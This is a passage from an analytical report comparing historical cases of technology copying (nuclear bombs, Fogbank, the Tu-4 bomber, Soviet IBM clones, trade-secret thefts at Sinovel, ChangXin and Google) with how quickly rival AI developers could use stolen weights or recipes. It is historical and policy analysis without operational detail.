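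Manufacturing depended on judgement too. For each type of weapon, factories sent designers 150 to 200 reports a month on parts with nicks and scratches, and the designers decided which flaws mattered. In one process, technicians had to see when a metal surface turned from shiny to slightly hazy, and no instrument did this as well as the human eye.

Many of the people interviewed were fighting a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in making their skills sound irreplaceable. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement was essential, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The more serious problem with this evidence is that these designers worked on compact, highly tuned weapons in which a small error could ruin the result, while simple bombs like the one the Soviet Union copied tolerate more error.

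### The case for materials and industry

The opposing view is that a country that can produce the fuel will manage the rest. The physicist Eugene Wigner took this view as early as 1943, when he advised a friend against joining Los Alamos because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. He was wrong about the effort, since Los Alamos ended up with about 3,000 technical staff, but he may have been right that producing the fuel takes the longest. MacKenzie's dates for the first five countries to build a bomb allow a rough comparison.

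| Country | Help with the design | Work began | First bomb test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed stolen description | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | Los Alamos veterans and their manual | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | Data that departing Soviet advisers had shredded | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |

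France took no longer than Britain, although none of its scientists had worked on the design of a bomb before. Money, industry and political commitment explain the order better than access to know-how does. All five countries also succeeded at the first attempt, which MacKenzie admits is awkward for the view that this knowledge is hard to pass on. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested this view in the 1960s by asking three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but they never had to cast an explosive lens or handle plutonium.

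Livermore's early tests come close to separating the effect of missing know-how from that of missing materials. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written and draw on the national stock of plutonium and uranium, but few of them had designed a weapon. Their first two bombs fizzled in the spring of 1953, and one was so weak that it left its test tower standing. Their first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected energy, and they had no success until March 1955.

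Livermore failed for two and a half years despite having plenty of fuel. But it had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and its first two bombs used an untried uranium compound. Its record shows how hard it is for newcomers to *improve* on a design they have only read about. Livermore might have reproduced the old design without much trouble.

Pakistan is a better example of copying. American officials said that China had given it the full design of a bomb successfully tested in 1966, and Dennis notes press reports that China also supplied enough uranium for two bombs in 1982. The officials said Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion. One of them said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". These reports rest on anonymous officials and journalists, but if they are right, a lack of know-how alone can delay a follower by years.

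Buying modern equipment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. From the mid-1970s Iraq acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs that were better than anything the early bomb-makers had. By 1991 it had at least five designs, each better than the last, but no bomb. Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to take the harder uranium route. MacKenzie also blames a shortage of skilled people, which delayed uranium production and bomb design.

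Dennis takes a middle position that fits most of this evidence. A country without the tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but it will probably succeed. The last column of the table suggests that these difficulties mainly affect a country's first bomb. Three of the four followers went from their first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had.

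### Fogbank, a material its own makers had to relearn

In 2000 the United States decided to resume making Fogbank, a secret material it had last made around 1990, to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead. Outside experts think the material sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The case comes close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's thought experiment, because the United States had stopped production and let its experts go.

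GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes the warheads, had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant survived. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. The auditors put the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing production took $22 million of that, and the rest paid for a substitute material and for keeping an assembly plant on standby.

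The problem with remaking Fogbank illustrates tacit knowledge. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing an article in a Los Alamos journal, reports that engineers rebuilt the process from historical records and the new plant made Fogbank that was purer than the original. They then discovered that an impurity in the old material was essential to how it worked, and had to change the process to put it back. Evidently, they had found nothing in the records about the impurity's importance.

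In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing the recipe but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had complicated the work. The Center, which campaigns for arms reductions, read the audit as a case of bad management. GAO's findings partly support this. The NNSA opened the new plant about a year late, had cut off money for the pilot plant in 2003, and shelved the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. An internal review of an earlier warhead had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

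The NNSA planned to open the new plant in March 2005 and allowed two years after that to relearn the process. The plant opened roughly a year late, and the NNSA was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about two years after the opening. So bad management accounts for most of the delay, and the relearning took about as long as planned. Even with the old records, a pilot plant and plenty of money, the original maker needed around two years to recover the know-how for a single material.

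### Copying a bomb and copying software

A rival that stole an AI developer's training recipe would still need compute, as Khariton needed plutonium. Stealing the weights would be more like stealing the bomb's finished core, which no atomic spy could carry out of the country. The four years the Soviets took to build a bomb from a stolen design are therefore very weak evidence of how soon a thief could use stolen weights.

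The four years also can't serve as an estimate for a stolen AI recipe. If a rival has to wait two years for chips and data centres, its engineers can spend that time studying the recipe and practising on smaller models, so their inexperience may not delay it at all. A rival that already has the chips is more like Livermore, which had fuel on hand and was limited only by its own competence. Export controls on chips could therefore hide a lack of know-how that could become apparent if the controls were lifted.

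The Soviet project also didn't have to try every approach to find the one that worked. That advantage would matter even more to an AI rival short of compute, but the rival would have to trust the stolen recipe, because checking it also uses compute.

Stolen code is an exact copy, so it would include any software equivalent of Fogbank's impurity, and a thief could run it without knowing that the detail mattered. But a rival will usually have to adapt stolen training code to different chips and replace data it didn't get. An engineer who tidies up a strange-looking step in the process could remove that detail and might not find out until the end of a very expensive training run.

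## Soviet copies of the B-29 bomber and the IBM System/360 computer

Soviet engineers copied an American bomber, the B-29, in about two years, under orders from Stalin not to improve the design. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies also copied the IBM System/360, a family of American computers, and IBM's *operating systems*, the programs that manage a computer and let other programs run on it. The copies worked, but IBM kept releasing new computers, and the Soviet Union and its allies eventually fell further behind. Copying the System/360 is the closest older parallel to using stolen AI code, because the engineers had the programs themselves as well as machines to study.

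### Taking a bomber apart

Starting in July 1944, three B-29s landed and one crashed in the Soviet Far East during the American bombing campaign against Japan. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It also kept the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev in June 1945 to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's own long-range bomber was behind schedule.

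Tupolev's team dismantled one B-29 in the reverse order of its assembly, kept another for reference, and flew the third to gather data and train crews. They measured, weighed, photographed and described every part and analysed its material. CBS News put the total at about 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings. Tupolev's bureau then assigned each part to an organisation that had to learn to make it. The National Interest's *One of America's Most Dangerous Bombers Also Flew for Russia and China* gives the total as 60 design bureaus and 900 factories.

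The Soviet engineers couldn't copy the B-29's aluminium parts exactly, because American sheet came in thicknesses based on the inch and Soviet mills rolled metric sheet. For each part, they had to work out how strong it needed to be, then decide whether slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. Too much thick sheet would have made the aircraft too heavy, but they kept it within 1% of its target weight.

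The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 used a Soviet engine. Soviet factories had been building American Wright engines under licence for years, and Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from a Canadian museum group, notes that the new engine's cylinders resembled those of a licensed American one. The engine therefore relied on know-how the Soviets had acquired legally before they saw a B-29. The electronics were harder to copy, because the B-29's gunners aimed by remote control using General Electric analog computers, which contained many parts that Soviet industry had never made. The team reproduced the system but attached it to Soviet cannon.

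Stalin had a practical reason to insist on an exact copy, because a change to one part could force changes to others. When suppliers lobbied to use their own products or methods, Tupolev made them follow the Boeing sample. He had already been a political prisoner and knew that the secret police might treat a harmless change as treason. Exact copying also lets a follower reproduce a part without knowing why it was designed that way. Where the engineers could not copy exactly, as with the aluminium, they had to learn the reasons for the design. They evidently learned enough to adapt it, because a passenger version flew in November 1946, six months before the bomber.

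The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. People had worked on it 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270 of them, and in October 1951 a Tu-4 became the first Soviet aircraft to drop an atomic bomb.

The Soviet team drew on 900 factories, which few rivals could mobilise, and it also had a fixed goal. The air force needed a bomber that could do what the B-29 had done in 1944, and Boeing's later designs would not reduce the Tu-4's range.

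### Why the Soviet bloc chose IBM's design

In the mid-1960s, a program written for one Soviet computer usually wouldn't run on another. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a line of small and large computers that could all run the same programs because they shared an *architecture*, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on. Another manufacturer can build a computer with the same architecture out of different circuits, and in principle it will run the same software.

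In January 1967 an official commission recommended the IBM architecture for a new series of Soviet computers, so that they could use IBM's existing programs. This account comes from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who was chief designer of the series from 1977 to 1990. In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who was in charge of software, proposed switching to a similar British or German design because the manufacturers were willing to help. That December the project's leaders decided to keep the IBM architecture, and Rameev left. By then five East European countries had joined the project. A senior planning official said that the programme involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers.

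The new computers were called Ryad, or the ES series, from the Russian for "unified series". The first, the ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971. The planners had hoped to start series production in 1970, but factories began making two of the smaller models only in late 1972, and large-scale production didn't start until 1974.

### Getting IBM's software

Much of what the project needed was public. IBM had customers all over the world, so it had to distribute its manuals and programs widely. Levin, who was deputy chief designer, recalls that many Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that IBM supplied much of the information about its software. Soviet owners of legally exported IBM computers could also join SHARE, a group of IBM customers who exchanged programs.

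Other material came through dealers abroad and through spies. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 computers in the mid-to-late 1960s, and East Germany acquired one, or at least major parts of one. But the project's programmers seem to have had little access to a real IBM machine at first. Levin writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that the project sent programmers to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer there. Its lead institute in Moscow started up a second-hand System/360 in 1971.

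Kuzminskiy, writing in Russian, reports that the Soviet Union tried and failed to license IBM's operating systems in 1967, and later failed to get a blanket licence for the software of IBM's next series, the System/370. The CIA's 1980 report concluded that technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the project more than the IBM hardware had. A thief of secret AI code would have less help of this kind, because there would be no published manuals and no other users to consult.

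### As long as IBM had taken

The lowest layer of IBM's software, the *microcode*, was the hardest to transfer. Microcode is a set of built-in instructions that control how the circuits carry out each step of a program. IBM had written its microcode for its own circuits, and it was practically useless on Soviet circuits, which ran at different speeds. The CIA found some evidence that the Soviets had tried to use it anyway, which may explain why early ES-1020s failed. The Soviets then wrote their own microcode.

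The operating systems transferred better. The Soviet versions had all the major features of IBM's, and even kept the commands and messages in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary. But Western experts cited in the 1980 report judged that duplicating these systems had taken about as long as IBM had taken to write them. By the Soviet designers' dates, the first deliveries of the operating systems came in 1973, about five years after work on the computers began in 1968. In 1977 the CIA thought the larger of the two systems would still need several more years of debugging.

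The Soviets had studied IBM's software thoroughly within a year or two of its release, but copying it still took a long time. The CIA blamed many small problems caused by differences between Soviet and IBM hardware, and low morale among the young programmers, who found the work tedious. It also thought that programmers couldn't easily learn from documents how to test a large system and make its parts work together. Some of the delay was due mainly to management. *The Scientific Research Center for Electronic Computer Technology*, Przhijalkovskiy's history of the lead institute, describes acute shortages of office space and skilled staff in 1968. After a merger that December, staff from the different organisations took a long time to learn to work together.

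The CIA also found that the Soviets had made no significant improvements to IBM's operating systems. It blamed this partly on a shortage of good programmers and partly on a lack of "deep appreciation" of why IBM had structured the systems that way. This resembles Naur's compiler case, in which a second team had the program and its documentation but not the understanding behind them.

The CIA was judging from outside, and the Soviet side gives a more flattering account. Przhijalkovskiy calls a later operating system, written by Czechoslovak and Hungarian programmers, "absolutely original". The CIA described the new Czechoslovak system as similar to one of IBM's and noted that its programmers were testing it on an IBM computer.

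East Germany made the best copy of the System/360. Its engineers dismantled, measured and analysed IBM equipment, much as Tupolev's team had done with the bomber. They spent at least 7,000 person-years to reach production prototypes. Their computer, the ES-1040, ran an unmodified IBM operating system and ordinary programs without problems, whereas Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 failed.

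The 1977 report credited East Germany's close cooperation with West German manufacturers. It also said the East Germans had tried to duplicate IBM's physical parts, but an ES-1040 circuit board described in the 1980 report didn't seem to copy any Western one. Perhaps taking the equipment apart mainly taught them how the computer had to behave, which they could then achieve with their own circuits.

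Copying IBM's design did not teach the Soviet bloc how to mass-produce computers. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) argued that having an IBM machine to inspect probably made it quicker to build a prototype, but no easier to move from a prototype to mass production. In 1971 a Soviet planner had hinted at an output of 12,000 to 15,000 computers by 1975, but the bloc made about 1,700. These computers also had much less memory than planned, too little for many IBM programs.

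### A snapshot and its maker

Przhijalkovskiy and the CIA give dates for several stages of the copying.

| Stage | In the West | In the Soviet bloc | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First System/360-type computer | 1965 | 1971 | 6 years |
| First System/370-type computer | 1970–71 | 1977 | 6–7 years |
| Main memory made of chips | 1971 | 1978 in East Germany, about 1980 in the Soviet Union | 7–9 years |
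| Large computer built from gate arrays, chips that each hold a hundred or more logic circuits | 1976 | 1988 | 12 years |

Most of the Soviet-bloc dates are for finished designs, so users had to wait longer. The second row also makes the copies look better than they were. The System/370's most important new feature was virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory, and the Soviet computers that factories were shipping in late 1979 still didn't have it.

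The CIA estimated in 1980 that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, so that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Przhijalkovskiy, who had every reason to defend the series, agrees that it fell further behind IBM in the 1980s. In this account, the main cause was the lack of advanced chips. Soviet chip factories didn't want to make gate arrays because the computer designers needed several hundred types in small numbers, which was unprofitable. The last big ES computer, which only partly followed IBM's newer architecture, was ready in 1995, and the factory made only one.

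The Soviets caught up with the System/360 as it was in the mid-1960s, but catching up with IBM itself was much harder because IBM kept improving its computers. A follower that takes six years to copy each generation stays six years behind, even if every copy is perfect. To close the gap, it has to copy each generation faster than the last or make improvements that the maker doesn't have. Copying a single version was enough for the Tu-4, but not for a computer series meant to stay compatible with IBM's.

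The maker can also move parts that a copy depends on out of the copier's reach. By 1980 IBM was putting more and more of its operating systems into microcode, which it kept secret. The CIA expected the Soviets to respond by spying on IBM itself, because public information would no longer be enough to stay compatible. Anthropic's remote settings for Claude Code are a similar obstacle, since someone with a copy of the program doesn't receive them.

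One lasting advantage of compatibility was that Soviet users could benefit from IBM's later work without anyone having to rewrite it, as long as they could get hold of it. According to Przhijalkovskiy, many users in the 1980s, above all government organisations, ran IBM's own VM and MVS operating systems on their ES computers instead of the Soviet ones. A rival that steals an AI developer's code once gets no later updates, but one with continuing access might benefit from them if it had kept its own systems similar enough to use them.

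### The argument over copying IBM

Critics say the decision to follow IBM ended original Soviet computer design. Kuzminskiy recounts that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the decision a great victory for the American side. Some Soviet designers had opposed it from the start. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, one of the best Soviet computers of the 1960s, saw no advantage in making small and large machines compatible, because he expected them to work on such different problems that nobody would need to move programs between them.

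The defenders' best argument is about software. Levin says that when the project began, nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write original operating systems and similar programs. In 1969 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, who had chaired the 1967 commission, told officials that Soviet software was at about the American level of 1960, which would put it nine years behind before the copying had produced anything.

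By the late 1970s, Soviet experts valued the application software used on IBM's architecture at $200 billion. The ES series gave far more people access to such software than earlier Soviet computers could have. According to Przhijalkovskiy, nearly 17,000 ES computers were built in the Soviet Union and Bulgaria, compared with 454 BESM-6s. Levin and Przhijalkovskiy both helped run the project, but the CIA also thought copying a proven design was sound in principle.

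*System software history in the USSR and in the world* (Prokhorov, 2026) describes Soviet work on original architectures for science and defence that continued alongside the ES series, the Soviet copies of the System/360. Lebedev's old institute, for example, went on to develop the Elbrus supercomputers. But the ES series took resources from other projects at its lead institute, where it got the best staff while the groups working on onboard and mobile military computers lost people and office space.

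The decision to copy is harder to blame for the growing gap. Goodman (1979) found in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that before the ES series, Soviet designers had already mostly built equivalents of Western computers, and had taken longer to do so than the original makers. An original Soviet design of the 1970s would also have had to use Soviet chips.

A Polish computer, the ES-1032, gives some idea of how much components mattered. It had the same architecture as the Soviet models but used a series of chips from the American company Texas Instruments. Przhijalkovskiy says the equivalent Soviet chips performed half as well. The ES-1032's processor, memory and data channels fitted into one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models needed three. It also had better circuit boards and chip-based memory, so the difference was not due to the chip series alone.

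Other companies copied IBM's architecture without falling behind. Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu in Japan sold IBM-compatible computers built from gate arrays in 1976, before IBM had any. They had access to advanced chips, and Amdahl's founder had been the chief architect of the System/360, so they started with know-how that the Soviet designers lacked.

Production of the large ES computers stopped in the 1990s. About 1,500 users then replaced theirs with cheap second-hand IBM machines, and companies that grew out of the old lead institute helped customers move their ES software to IBM computers.

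## Insiders who carried code, recipes or only experience

Amdahl could keep pace with IBM partly because its founder had designed IBM's computers. Anyone who moves to a rival takes that kind of experience along, and some people take files as well. Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, got both stolen code and an engineer who knew it. South Korean prosecutors say that ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker, got a manufacturing recipe and a group of Samsung engineers. Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand of Google's documents but had barely started a company that could use them. The founders of Mistral AI and xAI came from leading AI companies, and nobody seems to have accused them of taking files.

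| Follower | What it got | Time to a working product | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel | Source code and a senior engineer | About three months, by the victim's account | A US jury convicted the company |
| ChangXin | Allegedly about 600 process steps, plus Samsung engineers | About seven years | One person sentenced over an early leak; ten people charged in December 2025 |
| Zhisuan, Ding's start-up | 1,255 documents and one engineer | No product on record | A US jury convicted Ding of theft, and Ding is appealing |
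| Mistral AI | Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind | Five months | No accusation |
| xAI | Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere | Four to eight months, depending on the starting date | No accusation |

### Stolen code in a turbine within three months

AMSC, formerly American Superconductor, sold Sinovel software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. In early 2011 Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft of Trade Secrets*, Sinovel decided to steal the technology instead. Two Sinovel managers persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who ran the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join the company and bring the source code. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the code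 from a computer in Wisconsin. BreachExchange's *Sinovel Wind Group found guilty of IP theft valued at $800 million*, a mailing-list report, adds that Karabasevic resigned that month but could still get into the subsidiary's network in May.

AMSC said that in June 2011 its engineers found a Sinovel turbine in China running an unauthorised version of the software. If so, Sinovel had the stolen software running in a turbine about three months after the download. Sinovel also compiled the stolen code and copied the resulting program into several turbines in Massachusetts. The Justice Department doesn't date the copying, but BreachExchange says the scheme ran from January 2011 to December 2012, so the copying happened at most 21 months after the download.

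Sinovel had an unusually easy job because AMSC had written the code for Sinovel's own turbines, many of which were already running it as a finished program. The source code let Sinovel change the program and install it without paying. Sinovel also had a senior engineer from AMSC to help adapt it, so the case can't show how long Sinovel's staff would have needed with the files alone.

In January 2018, a federal jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, trade-secret theft and wire fraud. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. The verdict covered only the company, not the two managers, who lived in China, or Karabasevic, who lived in Serbia. An Austrian court had already sent Karabasevic to prison in 2011.

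The $550 million doesn't measure how much development time Sinovel saved. AMSC suffered so badly because it lost its biggest customer, and it cut almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce. The trial record also doesn't show that Sinovel could write the next generation of the software. Sinovel's sales collapsed over the following years, but a slump in the Chinese wind market and the company's other troubles could explain that even if it had the know-how.

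### Six hundred steps copied by hand

ChangXin had the much harder job of manufacturing DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's main memory, using what the industry calls a 10-nanometre-class process. Samsung was the first to mass-produce such chips, in February 2016, after five years of research that cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion), according to *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China* (Shaik, 2025). ChangXin started up the same year.

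In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul indicted ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's process to ChangXin. They said a Samsung researcher leaving for ChangXin had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps, according to Reuters. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* puts the number at 600 and says the researcher wrote them out by hand to get around Samsung's digital security. The steps run from printing patterns on the silicon to testing the finished chips. Such a list is about the closest thing an older industry has to an AI training recipe.

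ChangXin allegedly obtained the recipe along with people who could explain it. TechSpot reports that five of the ten people charged, including a former executive, had key roles in development, and that the other five held section-level jobs in development and research. Prosecutors say the accused worked through shell companies and frequently moved offices to avoid attention. ChangXin may also have hired other Samsung engineers who broke no law and so were not charged.

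DigiTimes reports that a court sentenced a defendant named Kim to seven years for an earlier leak, in which Samsung insiders helped Kim get technical data for ChangXin's first attempt at the process. The 600 steps were still an allegation when prosecutors announced the charges, as was the claim that a later team under an engineer named Yang reverse-engineered Samsung's designs, then tested and validated the results. Prosecutors also alleged that ChangXin succeeded in mass production because it used Samsung's technology, according to OODA Loop's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*.

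According to DigiTimes, ChangXin began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, the fourth company in the world to do so. It was seven years behind Samsung, a gap two years longer than Samsung's own research had taken. The second and third companies, SK Hynix and Micron, had made memory chips for decades and followed Samsung within about two years. If the prosecutors are right, ChangXin was a newcomer with Samsung's recipe and some of its engineers, and it still took more than three times as long to follow Samsung as those two did using their own research.

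ChangXin spent some of the seven years building factories, training workers and finding customers, which it would have needed to do even without Samsung's recipe. It also had know-how from technical documents it had legally acquired from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and it was already producing a less advanced kind of DRAM by 2019. Without the alleged theft, it might have needed ten years, or might never have caught up. The allegations are therefore compatible with a large saving of time, but they suggest that a detailed recipe and a few of the people who wrote it are not enough to let just anyone reproduce a difficult product quickly.

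### What Linwei Ding did with Google's documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps its AI chips work efficiently in large data centres. In May 2022 he began pasting the contents of internal documents into the Notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied 1,255 documents, or some 14,000 pages, over about a year, according to the government's count reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

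The documents described Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them and the software that makes thousands of chips act as one supercomputer. Ding worked mainly on software for chips that Google buys from another company. He had not helped design Google's own chips, so he had no more inside experience with those designs than a rival's engineer reading the same documents would have had.

By May 2023 Ding had founded Zhisuan, a Chinese start-up that planned to sell software for managing large groups of chips. He pitched it to investors in Beijing that November, while still working for Google. According to a slide quoted by The Wire China, fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build a platform with tens of thousands of chips, and Ding was one of them. Days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade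 it". Google learned of the pitch in late December, and the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, six weeks after the presentation.

At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors said the documents had let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Ding's lawyer replied that his client had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them. The published accounts of the trial describe no chip, program or working system that Ding or Zhisuan built from the documents.

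The defence also argued that nobody could have built much from the documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers compared them to one piece of a complex puzzle, said that Google's patents had already disclosed much of the technology, and attributed its value to the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure. Eslinger's *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (2026) reports that a technical expert for the defence testified that the documents wouldn't let anyone replicate Google's technology and had minimal value to competitors. This is close to the argument that followers lack equipment, not knowledge. But these claims came from people whose job was to defend Ding. His own boasts to investors suggest the opposite, although he also had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

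The jury didn't have to settle the question, because stealing a trade secret is a crime even if the thief never uses it. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers later pointed out that it had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). Those 97 may still be useful to a rival, because a document containing useful engineering can fail the legal test if its contents are public or its owner protected it badly. The defence had said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents.

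In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but he let the seven theft convictions stand, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered almost $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding has appealed, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

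The case doesn't show how long a rival would need to put the stolen material to use, because Google and the FBI intervened when Zhisuan had done little more than look for funding. A large company with its own chip designers and data centres might have learned a lot from the same 14,000 pages without leaving any evidence to put before a jury.

### Two companies that started with people

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked at DeepMind on how much data to use for a model of a given size. Lample and Lacroix had helped to create LLaMA at Meta, and they brought colleagues with them. Four of the 14 people who wrote Meta's LLaMA paper also co-wrote the paper on Mistral's first model.

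They released that model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023. It was about half the size of the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, Meta's latest family of models, but beat it on every benchmark in Mistral's own tests. Mistral said it had started from scratch and spent three months hiring the team, rebuilding the training software and designing a new way of preparing data. MosaicML had matched the smallest LLaMA without any of its makers, but Mistral's researchers improved on the models Meta had released in July.

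In December Mistral released a larger model, Mixtral, and reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 a year earlier.

Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July with 11 other founders, most of them from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. In early November xAI presented Grok-1, which it said it had developed in four months. Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. Models sometimes do well on such tests because the questions were in their training data, so xAI also tested the models on a Hungarian school mathematics exam published after it had collected Grok-1's training data. It marked the answers by hand and gave Grok-1 59%, Anthropic's Claude 2 55% and GPT-4 68%.

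Within a few months of starting, both companies had roughly matched what OpenAI had offered the public a year before. GPT-4 was still well ahead, and OpenAI had finished training it in 2022, before either company existed.

Closing the rest of the gap took longer and, in xAI's case, an enormous amount of compute. Mistral Large, released in February 2024, scored 81% on MMLU. Mensch said it had cost less than €20 million to train, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. xAI had said that the models ahead of Grok-1 used far more data and compute. It built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, then doubled it, and used the site to train Grok 3. In February 2025, 19 months after Musk announced the company, Grok 3 topped a popular ranking based on users' votes.

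### How much of it was the people

Sinovel took about three months and ChangXin seven years, mostly because their tasks were different. Both had files and people, if the Korean allegations are true, but Sinovel had to run a program on machines it already owned, while ChangXin had to set up an entire industrial process. The AI start-ups were somewhere in between, because they could rent or buy the same chips as everyone else but had to train their models themselves. The gap between Sinovel and ChangXin is far bigger than any between followers with files and followers without. The dates therefore don't show that people matter more than files, even though Mistral and xAI succeeded in months, ChangXin needed years and Ding built nothing.

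The cases also differ in funding. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, before it had a product, and Musk could pay for almost anything xAI needed. Ding was still looking for investors. Experienced founders attract capital partly because of where they have worked, so Mistral may have benefited as much from its founders' former employers' names, which helped it raise money for compute, as from the founders' knowledge of how to use that compute.

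DeepSeek is the best example of what a company could do in 2023 with fewer insiders. Liang Wenfeng founded it that July with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and hired mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities. By the end of November it had released a model with 67 billion weights that, in DeepSeek's own tests, beat the largest Llama 2 at reasoning, mathematics and programming. The model largely followed Meta's published design. DeepSeek took about as long as Mistral and xAI did to produce their first models, but it had few if any staff from the leading Western laboratories.

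DeepSeek's engineers were experienced, as High-Flyer had been running AI systems for years and had bought around 10,000 Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. Even so, the comparison suggests that by 2023 a well-funded team could learn most of what it needed from published papers, at least to match the leading models of the year before. A leader's former employees should help a rival more when the leader has published little, although DeepSeek also caught up quickly with OpenAI's o1, whose methods OpenAI had mostly kept private.

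Mistral and xAI are also famous because they did well, and the success rate for all start-ups founded by former employees of the big laboratories would be lower than these two examples suggest. For example, researchers from Google and OpenAI founded Adept in 2022 with similar experience and hundreds of millions of dollars, but it never released a leading general-purpose model, and Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues in 2024.

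It is also hard to know what people brought with them. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other secrets when OpenAI recruited them. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. The judge found that xAI had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts, or that the former employees had used the secrets in their new jobs. Any such use would be hard to see from outside, because an engineer who remembers that a certain learning rate worked will start the same training run as one who looks it up in a copied file.

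## How long imitation takes in industry, and how far apart AI developers are

The Sinovel, ChangXin and Mistral cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they may not be typical. Economists have measured how long imitation takes across larger groups of more ordinary products, and several organisations track how far other AI developers are behind the leaders. Nearly all of these figures describe legal imitation, and they measure time between very different start and end points.

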